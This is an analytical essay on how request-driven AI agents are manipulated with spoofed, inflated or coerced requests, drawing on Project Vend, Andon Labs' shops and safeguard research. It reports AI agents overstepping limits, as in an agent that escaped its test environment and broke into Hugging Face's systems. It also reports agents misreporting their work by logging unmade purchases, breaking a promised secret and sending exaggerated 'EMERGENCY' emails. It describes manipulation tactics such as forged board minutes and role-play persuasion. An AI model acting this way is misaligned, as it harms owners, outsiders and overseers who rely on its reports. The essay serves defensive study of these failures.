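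None of the experiments in this section tests a coerced request. The usual way of scoring an agent would miss the harm, which happens an hour after the agent correctly sends 40 kits to Hill post. A useful test would have to simulate the armed group, the staff's fear and what happens on the road after the truck leaves. It would also have to measure whether the agent could keep a secret from someone reading over the nurse's shoulder.

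In Shapira and colleagues' study, Ash promised to reply silently by email while protecting the non-owner's secret, but then revealed the secret's existence in a public Discord channel. An agent that handled a duress signal the same way could expose the person who sent it.

### Whether better models and design will fix this

Shapira and colleagues divide the failures into those that better engineering could probably fix and those that may require a different kind of system. They put prompt injection in the second group because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text as tokens in a single sequence. In their view, a model therefore can't reliably authenticate an instruction, and adding a login system doesn't entirely solve the problem.

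An owner can move important decisions out of the model. In the tests by Olieslagers and colleagues, Fo's underlying model still tried to send much the same unapproved emails when its safeguards were on, but a separate check held many of them and asked the user. With the check, Fo went ahead in 91% of the cases where it should have, compared with 94–95% for the models without Fo's software. It also took more of the user's time, since the simulated user replied 0.82 times per trust test with Fo and between 0.23 and 0.50 times with the basic models. Those extra replies are reasonable for a personal assistant, but requiring them would defeat the purpose of a request-driven agent.

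A claim of authority can in principle be verified technically, since a computer can check a password or cryptographic key without interpreting prose. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) contrasts such checks with relying on an AI assistant's reading of a conversation. An assistant can correctly answer that it cannot verify someone's claim to be its developer, but when researchers asked four assistants to devise a procedure for checking the claim, their behaviour diverged sharply. Verification is therefore better handled outside the conversation. Poor design outside the model can also undo improvements to the model itself. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports average success rates above 60% for attacks on OpenClaw through files that the agent trusts, such as its memory.

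A key can't tell an agent whether 30 people are bleeding. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility argument applies to claims of this kind, and it goes as follows:

1. In one situation, the claim in a message is true and the agent should act. In another, an attacker has sent the same message and the claim is false.
2. The agent runs every check available to it, and the results are the same in both situations.
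3. The agent therefore has to act with the same probability, *p*, in both.
4. It wrongly helps the attacker with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest requester with probability 1 − *p*. Lowering one error raises the other by the same amount.

Suppose the agent receives 100 messages like the one from Bridge post, and 90 are true. If it acts on all of them, it helps 90 posts and loses ten shipments. If it acts on half at random, it helps 45 and loses five. No policy that relies on the messages alone can help more than nine posts for each shipment it loses.

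The proof is sound but narrower than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that there are two situations the agent cannot tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on which checks the agent has. Independent evidence could separate true reports from false ones. The proof also has little to do with AI, because an aid officer with only the same message would face the same choice.

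The evidence therefore supports the optimists on false claims of authority, as long as the owner checks identity outside the model, and the pessimists on claims of need that nobody can check in time. The evidence on pressure is mixed. Susceptibility varies too much between models to be an unavoidable feature of language models, but persistent attackers still persuaded agents that had resisted their first attempts. A stronger model might catch more false reports by noticing, for example, that a described injury doesn't fit the weapon, but a trader could use the same model to write a report without that mistake.

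## AI agents observed in shops and customer service

In early 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, set up the shop and stocked the fridge. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the goods and set the prices, and staff sent it requests on the chat service Slack. Unlike most laboratory tests, the shop had real stock and repeat customers.

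Anthropic reported that staff talked Claudius, the Claude-based agent running its shop, into issuing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly every customer qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. The shop lost money, most steeply on metal cubes it sold below cost. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

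### A supervisor with the same weaknesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, became its boss, setting sales targets and deciding whether customers should get lenient treatment.

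After Seymour, the supervisor, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs a shop $2, whereas a full refund costs $10, so one unnecessary refund cancels the savings from five avoided discounts. Anthropic didn't publish the value of each kind of concession, so it is unclear whether customers got more or less overall. An owner who tracked only discounts would have considered Seymour a success. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Seymour.

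Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or 89% of the requests. Some approvals were probably correct, since a customer whose order never arrives should get a refund. But customers who know that most appeals succeed will keep appealing, much as communities in eastern Congo kept raising alerts when nearly every assessment led to aid.

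The two agents, Claudius and Seymour, ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many blind spots. A supervisor is useful as a second check only if it catches mistakes the first agent missed, so it adds little if the same stories fool both. The two also tended to encourage each other, and on some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours.

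Required procedures helped more than Seymour did. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to check both before replying. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. The procedure probably helped because it brought in evidence from outside the conversation. A customer can flatter an agent into thinking that a cube should cost $20, but can't change the price on a supplier's website. Seymour, by contrast, had to judge the same appeals as Claudius and had much the same judgement.

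This ranking of the changes is Anthropic's opinion, not the result of a controlled comparison. The company changed the model, tools, instructions and management during the same months. Its staff also grew tired of haggling, so some of the improvement may have come from customers haggling less. Such fatigue makes a shop's profits a poor measure of how well its agent resists manipulation. It rarely affects laboratory tests, because the attacker in a test doesn't get bored.

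### An invented vote and a forged board

Claudius had no procedure for checking votes. When staff were choosing a name for the AI agent that would be the new chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then convinced Claudius, without offering any evidence, that their entire part of the company had voted for it. The colleague next proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the agent with appointing a chief executive, and announced that Mihir had won the job. The people running the project had to give the job back to Seymour.

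Claudius counted one person's message as the votes of a whole department. The claim about the department was a spoofed request. It had much the same effect as a Sybil attack but required no false accounts. Claudius could have made the trick much harder by asking each employee to vote from their own Slack account.

In November 2025 the experiment moved to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where reporters tested both versions of the agent over three weeks. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after the machine, described the test in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The first version followed its rules while only a handful of people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them, Katherine Long, exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent, Claudius, to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced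 a day of free goods. Another journalist invented a company rule, told the agent it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging, after which all the prices dropped to zero. The agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, gave them all away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

The second version, with Seymour in charge, refused price cuts for a while. Long came back with a PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She added minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour. After the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the decision and everything was free again.

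Seymour, the supervising agent, could have blocked another request for free snacks, so Long used the forged papers to remove its authority to block anything. Seymour also heard about the board from the agent it was supposed to supervise. Both agents considered the papers, but neither checked with Andon Labs, which had set up the business and would have known that no such board existed.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because old conversations and instructions had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. This explanation fits the first version's behaviour, which weakened as messages accumulated. A laboratory test would miss that change if every trial began with an empty conversation. But the forged papers might also have fooled a fresh copy of the agent, which would be easy to test by showing them to one. Anthropic's Logan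 Graham also told Stern that the model had fewer protections than the versions customers use.

### Customers who were playing

Many customers worked at technology companies and enjoyed trying to fool the agents. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025), which covers seven vending machines with more than 500 users, describes several attempts to trick the agents on most days at every site.

Some customers got excessive discounts without telling a false story. During a "happy hour", an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, corrected the agent's arithmetic, and received $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. It had also begun scoring customers' trustworthiness in each message at a customer's request, and it gave this buyer ten out of ten.

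Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, more than three times the total sales of all seven machines. The loss was on paper, because the shop had only about $1,000 in its account and could not have supplied the goods. The agent cancelled orders from the happy hour after someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable. Andon Labs finds that such reminders work well, but they depend on a well-meaning person noticing the problem in time.

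The buyer hadn't lied about who they were or what they needed, so the false credits don't fit any of the three kinds of manipulation. The agent made a terrible offer and the customer accepted it. Checking the buyer's identity wouldn't have prevented the sale, but a fixed rule in the payment software against selling below cost would have. In the medical-kit example, the equivalent is a limit on how many kits any post can receive in a day, however good its reasons sound.

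Andon Labs acknowledges that its playful customers make the tests less realistic. They probably tried to cheat far more often than ordinary shoppers would, so the number of successful tricks is a poor guide to how often an agent in a normal shop would lose money. But few of them had much to gain. A trader in eastern Congo could make about $60 on each false name and had good reason to keep the method secret, while an Anthropic employee who got a free tungsten cube would probably tell colleagues. The records may therefore overstate how often people try to cheat and understate how long a serious cheat could go unnoticed. They also contain no requests that customers were coerced into making.

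The companies that published most of these records had a commercial interest in them. Anthropic sells the model, and Andon Labs builds businesses around such agents. Both published embarrassing failures, which makes their accounts more credible, but they chose the examples and didn't release complete logs. Stern's account is more independent, although the snack machine's failures made a better story for her than smooth operation would have.

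### Andon Labs' shop and café in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which hired staff and chose the stock. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* cites an NBC News report that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a Google model for speech. One customer offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in return for a discount, and Luna agreed to give the customer a free sweatshirt. An NBC News reporter tried the same approach to get a candle, and Luna refused.

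Two requests are too few to tell whether Luna had become more careful, found the reporter less convincing, or would have answered either person differently on another day. If its answers do vary, a customer who is refused can ask again and may get a different answer. Luna also couldn't check at the till whether the customer would ever make the video. It could have promised to hand over the sweatshirt once the video was online, instead of relying on the customer's word.

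In a later test, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break an Andon Labs agent, Vendo, that was buying supplies for a conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo refused, which looks like progress since the forged board minutes. However, the journalists were also asking for firearms and marijuana, and Lichtenberg doesn't say what the letter was meant to obtain. If it was something prohibited, Vendo may have refused because of the goods without recognising the forgery.

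Ordinary requests caused Vendo more trouble. When dozens arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. As with Ash in the laboratory, the agent's records didn't prove that it had done the job. It rushed to order everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived just in time. Many honest requests can disrupt an agent as badly as a few false ones, and an aid agent is likely to receive many honest requests at once.

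Andon Labs' agents also forgot things in quieter conditions. In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Mona, a Gemini-based agent that runs a café for Andon Labs in Stockholm, forgot what it had already ordered. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed its limited context window, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. An agent can't apply a rule against repeat requests if it forgets the first request, so the owner has to store both the rule and the record of past requests where the software will retrieve them every time.

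Mona also exaggerated the urgency of its own requests. When it made a mistake in an order, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY", according to an Andon Labs passage quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Willison, a software developer, objects that the experiment takes up the time of people who never agreed to join it, and wants a person to approve any message that affects outsiders. Suppliers who receive many of these emails will also learn to ignore the word "emergency".

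No public report seems to describe a customer defrauding Luna or Mona on the scale of the happy-hour credits. Better models may be part of the reason, but the two businesses also had very few customers. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. By September Luna had only $60,000 left of its original $100,000, mainly because sales lagged far behind the cost of running the model. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes this figure from SFGate, adds that the dismissed employee had also charged snacks to the store's card, without needing to persuade Luna of anything.

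People also did more of the work than the phrase "AI-run shop" suggests. SFGate's reporter wrote that humans still had to approve Luna's decisions, and a clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignored its instructions. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. That criticism is a reason to be careful with the company's claims of success, though it doesn't make the reported failures less real. Andon Labs' software gives agents access to email, phones and bank accounts. In September the company began taking applications to use it from other organisations, whose customers may treat the agents less playfully.

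### Invented photographs in refund claims

Online retailers already deal with people who lie for money. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) describes a customer who told the bedding company Boll & Branch that a set of sheets had arrived torn, and sent photographs. The company usually ships a replacement as soon as it sees a picture of the damage. But its chief executive, Scott Tannen, noticed that the rip didn't look like torn cotton, and one image carried an AI watermark. Staff asked the customer to show the damage on a video call and never heard back.

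Bogg, which makes plastic tote bags, received a complaint about twisted straps and replied with instructions for straightening them. The customer then reported a rip and sent a second photograph, which was the first one with a tear added. The material in it had torn in a way the real plastic wouldn't.

A photograph used to be fairly good evidence because faking one took some skill. Now a customer can fake one in seconds, so it proves little more than the written complaint that comes with it. Both companies caught the fakes because of mistakes in the images, and better image generators will make fewer mistakes. A company can get stronger evidence by asking to see the torn sheets on a live video call, at least until live video is as easy to fake, or by having the customer return the torn bag. Bogg now demands the bag back when a defect looks suspicious, although shipping such a large item is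 expensive. Boll & Branch is considering warehouse inspections and plans to look more closely at customers' past purchases and returns.

The number of such claims is uncertain. Bogg sees a couple a month, and Boll & Branch found a handful when it reviewed recent cases, but Tannen admits that others probably got through. Companies that sell fraud detection describe a much faster increase, but they have a commercial interest in doing so. *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* (Husain, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a café accused a customer of using an AI-generated photograph to claim a refund for a food delivery.

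At Boll & Branch and Bogg, people handled the claims, so these cases are evidence of what requesters try but not of how often an AI agent would believe them. Modern Retail reports that retailers are replacing customer-service staff with AI to save money, which makes it more likely that a fake will get through. An executive at Signifyd, which sells fraud-prevention software, told the publication that fraudsters also use language models to write large numbers of angry messages and learn which ones win refunds. Signifyd has a commercial interest in this claim, but the program that Wang and colleagues used against bargaining agents improved its tactics in much the same way.

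Stricter checks also affect people whose sheets really are torn. Maggie Kwasnica, who manages customer experience at Bogg, complained that fraud "ruins it for everybody else" because honest customers have to go through the extra steps too. A delay that is a nuisance to a customer with a torn bag could be fatal to a field post's patients.

A customer's history can help a retailer decide whom to check, but it wouldn't have stopped the Waymo prank of July 2025. Each of the 50 orders looked normal on its own, so Waymo would have had to compare them before sending the cars. The no-show charge was too small to deter anyone who wanted to join in. Such a comparison is harder for an aid agent to interpret, because 50 calls for help from one street in the same minute could be a prank or a sign that a building has collapsed.

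## Safeguards and how well they have been tested

A safeguard against pranks can also block real calls for help, so an agent's owner has to count both the false and the honest requests that the safeguard blocks. Most safeguards for request-driven agents are supported by proofs or expert advice. The few experiments involved robots, simulated conversations or office tasks, not people asking for aid.

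### Signed credentials

Suppose Hill post orders its kits through a software agent, and the medical-kit agent needs to know whether that software acts for Hill. Under the scheme Ramil and colleagues propose, Hill's director would sign a credential with a private digital key. The credential names the director and the software, and states what the software may do (for example, request up to 50 kits a day) and when the permission starts and ends. The software signs its requests with a separate key. Anyone can check the signatures against public keys in a shared registry, without contacting Hill.

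An action goes ahead only if the director is the software's registered owner, the credential covers the action, the permission hasn't expired and the director hasn't revoked it. The scheme runs these checks in a program on a blockchain, outside the AI model, so an attacker can't bypass them by persuading the agent.

The director can revoke a credential early by entering it on a public list, but the entry takes time to become final, so large actions have to wait. In the paper's worked example, a $50,000 trade waits about 13 minutes and a revocation takes about four minutes to become final. The owner therefore has about nine minutes to notice a problem and revoke the credential. That may be enough for a trader who gets automatic alerts, but probably not for a clinic director in an operating theatre.

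The scheme has not been tested in the field, but Ramil and colleagues prove that nobody without Hill's private key has more than a negligible chance of passing as Hill. The proof doesn't cover someone who registers 400 new posts, each with a valid key. Ramil and colleagues expect registration fees to make that too expensive. This seems optimistic, given how cheaply people can fake an agent's reputation on the public blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied.

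Somebody also has to vouch that Hill is a real post. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, finds that the technical standards are mature but that no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, began issuing their security certificates. Revoking a credential is also difficult without a central provider, because nobody can reliably notify everyone who might check it. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, so a field post that loses its connection for a week could find that its credential has lapsed when it needs supplies.

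The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agent standards on 17 February 2026. According to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST invited comments on agent security until 9 March and on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation until 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the identity project concerns agents inside businesses, may lead to a demonstration and is not binding. A demonstration for businesses would help with software that belongs to a known organisation, but not with a group outside any company's directory, such as a village committee that shares one phone.

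Even a perfect credential shows only who sent a request, not whether the request is true.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI, and the companies discovered the link only when they brought their investigations together. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) cite this case and propose a quicker way to find the account behind an agent.

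An aid agency could use their method when it suspects that an AI agent is sending false requests:

1. The agency replies with a distinctive marker, such as an unusual case number.
2. The sender's agent reads the reply, which passes the marker to the company that hosts its model.
3. An authorised investigator gives that company the marker and the time of the reply.
4. The company searches its logs for those few minutes and finds the account.

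When nobody tried to evade the search, it found every case number that the researchers had placed in a conversation. But a dishonest owner can have another program reword incoming text before the model sees it. For such owners, the researchers hid a combination of five broader properties in the text, such as its tone and topic, and counted a match when most of them turned up in the logs. The table gives the percentage of marked sessions that the search found, followed by the percentage of unmarked sessions that it matched by mistake:

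| Setting | No evasion | General rewording | Targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9 | 96.2 | 93.9 | 10.6 |
| Conversations | 96.4 | 83.1 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 3.6 |

In targeted rewriting, the evader knows the full list of possible properties and replaces any it finds. This defeated most searches of conversations, the closest of the three kinds of text searched to aid requests. But when the search used nine properties instead of five, it found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. The rewriting doubled the length of messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers, so an agent that hides this way does its job less well.

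Even a low rate of false matches can flag many innocent conversations. If 10,000 conversations are under way, a rate of 1.5% produces 150 innocent matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting cut the rate to 0.2%, or 20 innocent matches, but found only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for investigators. An owner who automatically banned every match would cut off many honest requesters.

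The method works only for models that a company hosts, so it cannot trace a fraudster who runs a model on private hardware or types the messages by hand. The tracing also happens after the event, when the truck may already have left. If an armed group forces Hill's staff to send a request through Hill's software, the trace leads to Hill rather than to the group.

### Radio fingerprints in robot teams

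Robots that communicate by radio can examine the signal itself as well as the message, which the recipient of an email can't do. In *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks*, Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017) used the signal to detect one transmitter posing as many clients, each asking a robot for coverage or a delivery.

A Wi-Fi signal travels straight to the receiver and also bounces off walls, so it may arrive strongly from one direction and weakly from another. This pattern of strengths and directions acts as a fingerprint of the sender's location. Measuring it normally takes a bulky array of antennas, but a small robot can do it by turning on the spot and combining several readings from an ordinary Wi-Fi card. A sender can put any name or location in a message but can't control how the walls reflect the signal, so if one transmitter pretends to be ten clients, all ten have nearly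 the same fingerprint.

The software gives each client a confidence score, close to one for real clients and close to zero for false ones. A robot that positions itself near demand can weight each client by this score, while a delivery drone can use it to decide whom to serve. In indoor tests with two flying robots and ten ground robots, the system detected 96% of false clients. When more than three-quarters of the clients were false, the flying robots still settled an average of 3 cm from their ideal positions. These results are impressive, but the opponent was limited. Each attacker had one antenna, and the robots providing the service were all honest.

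*Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020) considers the harder case of attackers who work together to escape signal checks. In *Crowd Vetting* (2020), each robot shares a provisional list of the neighbours it trusts, then uses the others' lists to reach a final decision. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) notes that noise makes any signal-based guarantee probabilistic, and proposes digital signatures as a firmer basis.

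Recent studies examine how a team of robots should behave when some members may be compromised. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025), each robot takes account of how sure it is that a neighbour is legitimate. The paper proves that the honest robots can still coordinate if the trust readings are right on average and the honest robots are well enough connected without the malicious ones. A designer has to choose between better coordination and faster work. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) studies when to remove a suspect robot from a team's route plan, because a plan that relies on a compromised member won't match what the team does.

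Little of this helps an aid agent that receives requests over the internet, because it never picks up the sender's own radio signal. Even with direct radio contact, five families sharing one transmitter would look much like one person posing as five.

### Limits on what a requester or area can draw

A limit reduces the damage from a false request even if nobody detects the lie. If no post can draw more than 40 kits a day, Town gets at most 40 even if it claims 80 critical patients. A limit per post does little against someone who invents several posts, so the owner also needs a limit per area. Suppose Hill and the invented Bridge post share an area limit of 60 kits. If Bridge comes first and gets 30, Hill gets 30 for its 40 wounded. The area limit protects supplies for the rest of the country, but Hill's patients go short.

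*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends quotas for shared resources, with automatic slowdowns or pauses when total use passes a threshold. It cites simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which AI agents sharing a fishery or pasture usually exhausted it quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. The simulations suggest that shared resources need protection, but they don't show which limits work. The Gradient Institute acknowledges that thresholds are hard to set and advises owners to keep them secret so that agents can't game them. However, secrecy also prevents honest agents from planning their use to fit the limits.

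A limit based on last year's requests will cause its worst errors in the largest emergencies. It would hold back supplies from a post with 90 wounded after an unprecedented attack. Someone has to be able to lift the limit quickly, which makes that person a target for false stories.

### Separating reading from release

An owner can divide the agent in two. One component reads messages but cannot release anything. It fills in a form with fixed fields for the sender, place, number of patients and urgency. An ordinary program receives only the form, checks the credential, the limits and the stock, and then releases the kits. A paragraph claiming that the director has already approved the shipment has no effect, because the form has no field for it. If a field is empty, the first component must ask the sender instead of guessing.

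This is strong protection against prompt injection and false claims of authority, but a false request such as "Bridge post, 30 wounded, critical" still fits the form. The releasing program needs evidence from another source to catch the lie, just as Anthropic's shop agent did better once it had to look up prices. Without that evidence, the first component's mistake goes uncorrected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study by Barrak of AI agents working in sequence, in which the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

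Using a different AI model as the second component may help less than an owner expects. The Gradient Institute cites Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An ordinary program with fixed rules avoids that problem, but it can't take account of unusual needs. For example, if staff at a post report that the road is flooded and ask for a boat, the program may send a truck.

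### Staged and reversible delivery

The agent could send ten kits to Bridge post and release the other 20 after someone confirms that the patients exist. If the post is fictitious, the owner loses ten kits instead of 30. The confirmation has to come from the driver or another independent source, since a fraudster will also confirm receipt. A dishonest requester can still behave well while the amounts are small and then cheat on a large one.

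For purchases and payments, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a waiting period in which the owner can cancel. During that period, an owner can stop a cash transfer or turn a truck round, but cannot recover a dressing that a nurse has already used. The Gradient Institute did not test these waiting periods, which help only if someone is watching.

Smaller deliveries reduce how much an armed group can seize at once. But the group on Hill's road takes 15 of every 40 kits, and it would get as many from four small deliveries if it took the same share of each. More trips also put the driver in danger more often, and remote posts wait longest for the second truck.

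### Handing a request to a person

The usual advice is to let the agent handle small, reversible decisions and send large or unusual ones to a person. In the closest test, by Olieslagers and colleagues, pausing to ask the user helped, but the simulated user knew the right answer. A duty officer who receives the message from Bridge post may know no more than the agent.

People also get tired, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how reviewers who face a stream of approvals come to trust the system too much and eventually approve by reflex. If an agent flags 200 requests in a day and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews take nearly 17 hours. A flood or an attack would produce the most flagged requests when staff had the least time to review them.

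The Gradient Institute therefore recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the owner should slow the agent down or add staff. The institute also suggests secretly inserting requests the owner knows are false and counting how many the reviewers catch. That would be an inexpensive test of whether human review works, although it wouldn't detect reviewers who take bribes, as registration staff did in Congo.

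### Which safeguard addresses which manipulation

In the table below, "tested" means that an experiment measured the safeguard against something close to the manipulation in question. "Argued" means that the support comes from a proof, a model or expert advice, and "unsupported" means that there is no good reason yet to expect the safeguard to help much. The table also includes three safeguards from earlier sections.

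| Safeguard | Spoofed | Inflated | Coerced | Honest people most likely to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed credentials | Argued | Unsupported | Unsupported | Those without documents or a connection |
| Tracing to an owner | Tested | Unsupported | Unsupported | Account holders who match by chance |
| Radio fingerprints | Tested | Unsupported | Unsupported | Those who share a transmitter |
| Limits on requesters and areas | Argued | Argued | Unsupported | Places with exceptional emergencies |
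| Separate reading and release | Argued | Argued | Unsupported | Those whose needs don't fit the form |
| Staged or reversible delivery | Argued | Argued | Argued | Remote posts |
| Handover to a person | Argued | Argued | Argued | Everyone waiting for review |
| Random checks with penalties | Argued | Argued | Unsupported | Families waiting for an inspector |
| Scoring rules designed for gaming | Unsupported | Tested | Unsupported | Those whose need shows only in signals that are easy to fake |
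| Duress signals | Unsupported | Unsupported | Argued | Senders whom the coercer catches |

None of the safeguards in the table has been tested against coercion. Identity checks do little against it because the victim is who they claim to be, and the checks could make matters worse. A register that allows each person only one account protects well against false names, but it also stops an agency from giving a camp resident a second account that the camp owner doesn't know about. Handing the request over to an official is more promising because the official may find a response that doesn't expose the victim, but the official first has to learn about the coercion.

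### Wrongful refusal

A wounded person goes without a kit whether the agent rejects an honest request or a trader steals the kit. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 are false. A check that catches 90% of false requests and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones will stop 45 frauds and turn away about 48 honest requesters. If only ten requests are false, the same check will stop nine frauds and turn away about 50 honest requesters. A high detection rate therefore means little without the rate of wrongful refusal and some idea of how common fraud is.

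These errors affect some groups more than others. People who fled at night may have left their documents behind. A scanner may fail to read fingerprints worn down by age or manual work, and an online check excludes people without a phone or signal. Many of these people are poorer than average or in more urgent need, so a check meant to reserve aid for eligible people can exclude some of those who need it most.

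Requiring several checks in a row can shut out more honest people. If each of three checks accepts 95% of honest people and the failures are unrelated, about 14% of honest people fail at least one. If the same people fail all three, the total is only 5%, but those people have no way through. They may also be unable to appeal if the appeal requires the same phone or document.

Wrongful refusals are also harder to detect than fraud. Stolen kits eventually lead to a shortage or a donor's complaint, whereas the agent may log an honest person's rejection as a successful block. An owner can correct for this by investigating a random sample of refusals as carefully as a sample of approvals. The agent can also offer another way to verify a request, such as a visit or a trusted local witness. Fraudsters will try to exploit this too, but a small first delivery limits what they can gain.

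### Strict checks or speed

The first argument for strict checks is that kits are scarce, so each one sent to an invented post is unavailable elsewhere. Fraud that succeeds easily also attracts imitators, who can use software to send thousands of requests. When fraud is discovered, donors may stop helping everyone, as happened in Congo and Ethiopia.

The argument for delivering aid quickly is that some people die while they wait, and in Somalia even aid that gatekeepers taxed heavily saved many lives. Most requests in an emergency may well be true, so checking them before delivery mainly delays honest people.

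The choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *q* be the chance that a request is true, *D* the harm that a delay causes if it is true, and *W* the harm from wasting the supplies if it is false. If a check always reveals the truth, checking first is better when

(1 − *q*)*W* > *qD*.

If nine requests in ten are true, checking first is justified only when wasting the supplies would do more than nine times as much harm as the delay. When Bridge post asks for 30 kits, people who are bleeding could die during a two-hour check, while a false request would take kits from Town's stable patients. The agent should probably send the truck. If Bridge asks for all 100 kits, the case for checking first is much stronger, because a false request would leave the 70 wounded at Hill and River with none.

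Limits and staged deliveries keep *W* small, so the agent can act quickly on the first few kits and check the rest while the truck is on the road. But *q* will fall if people learn that nobody ever checks a request marked "critical". Once only half of such requests are true, checking first is better whenever waste does more harm than delay, so false requests end up delaying help for honest people. The owner can slow the fall in *q* by investigating some urgent deliveries afterwards, when doing so no longer delays anyone's treatment.
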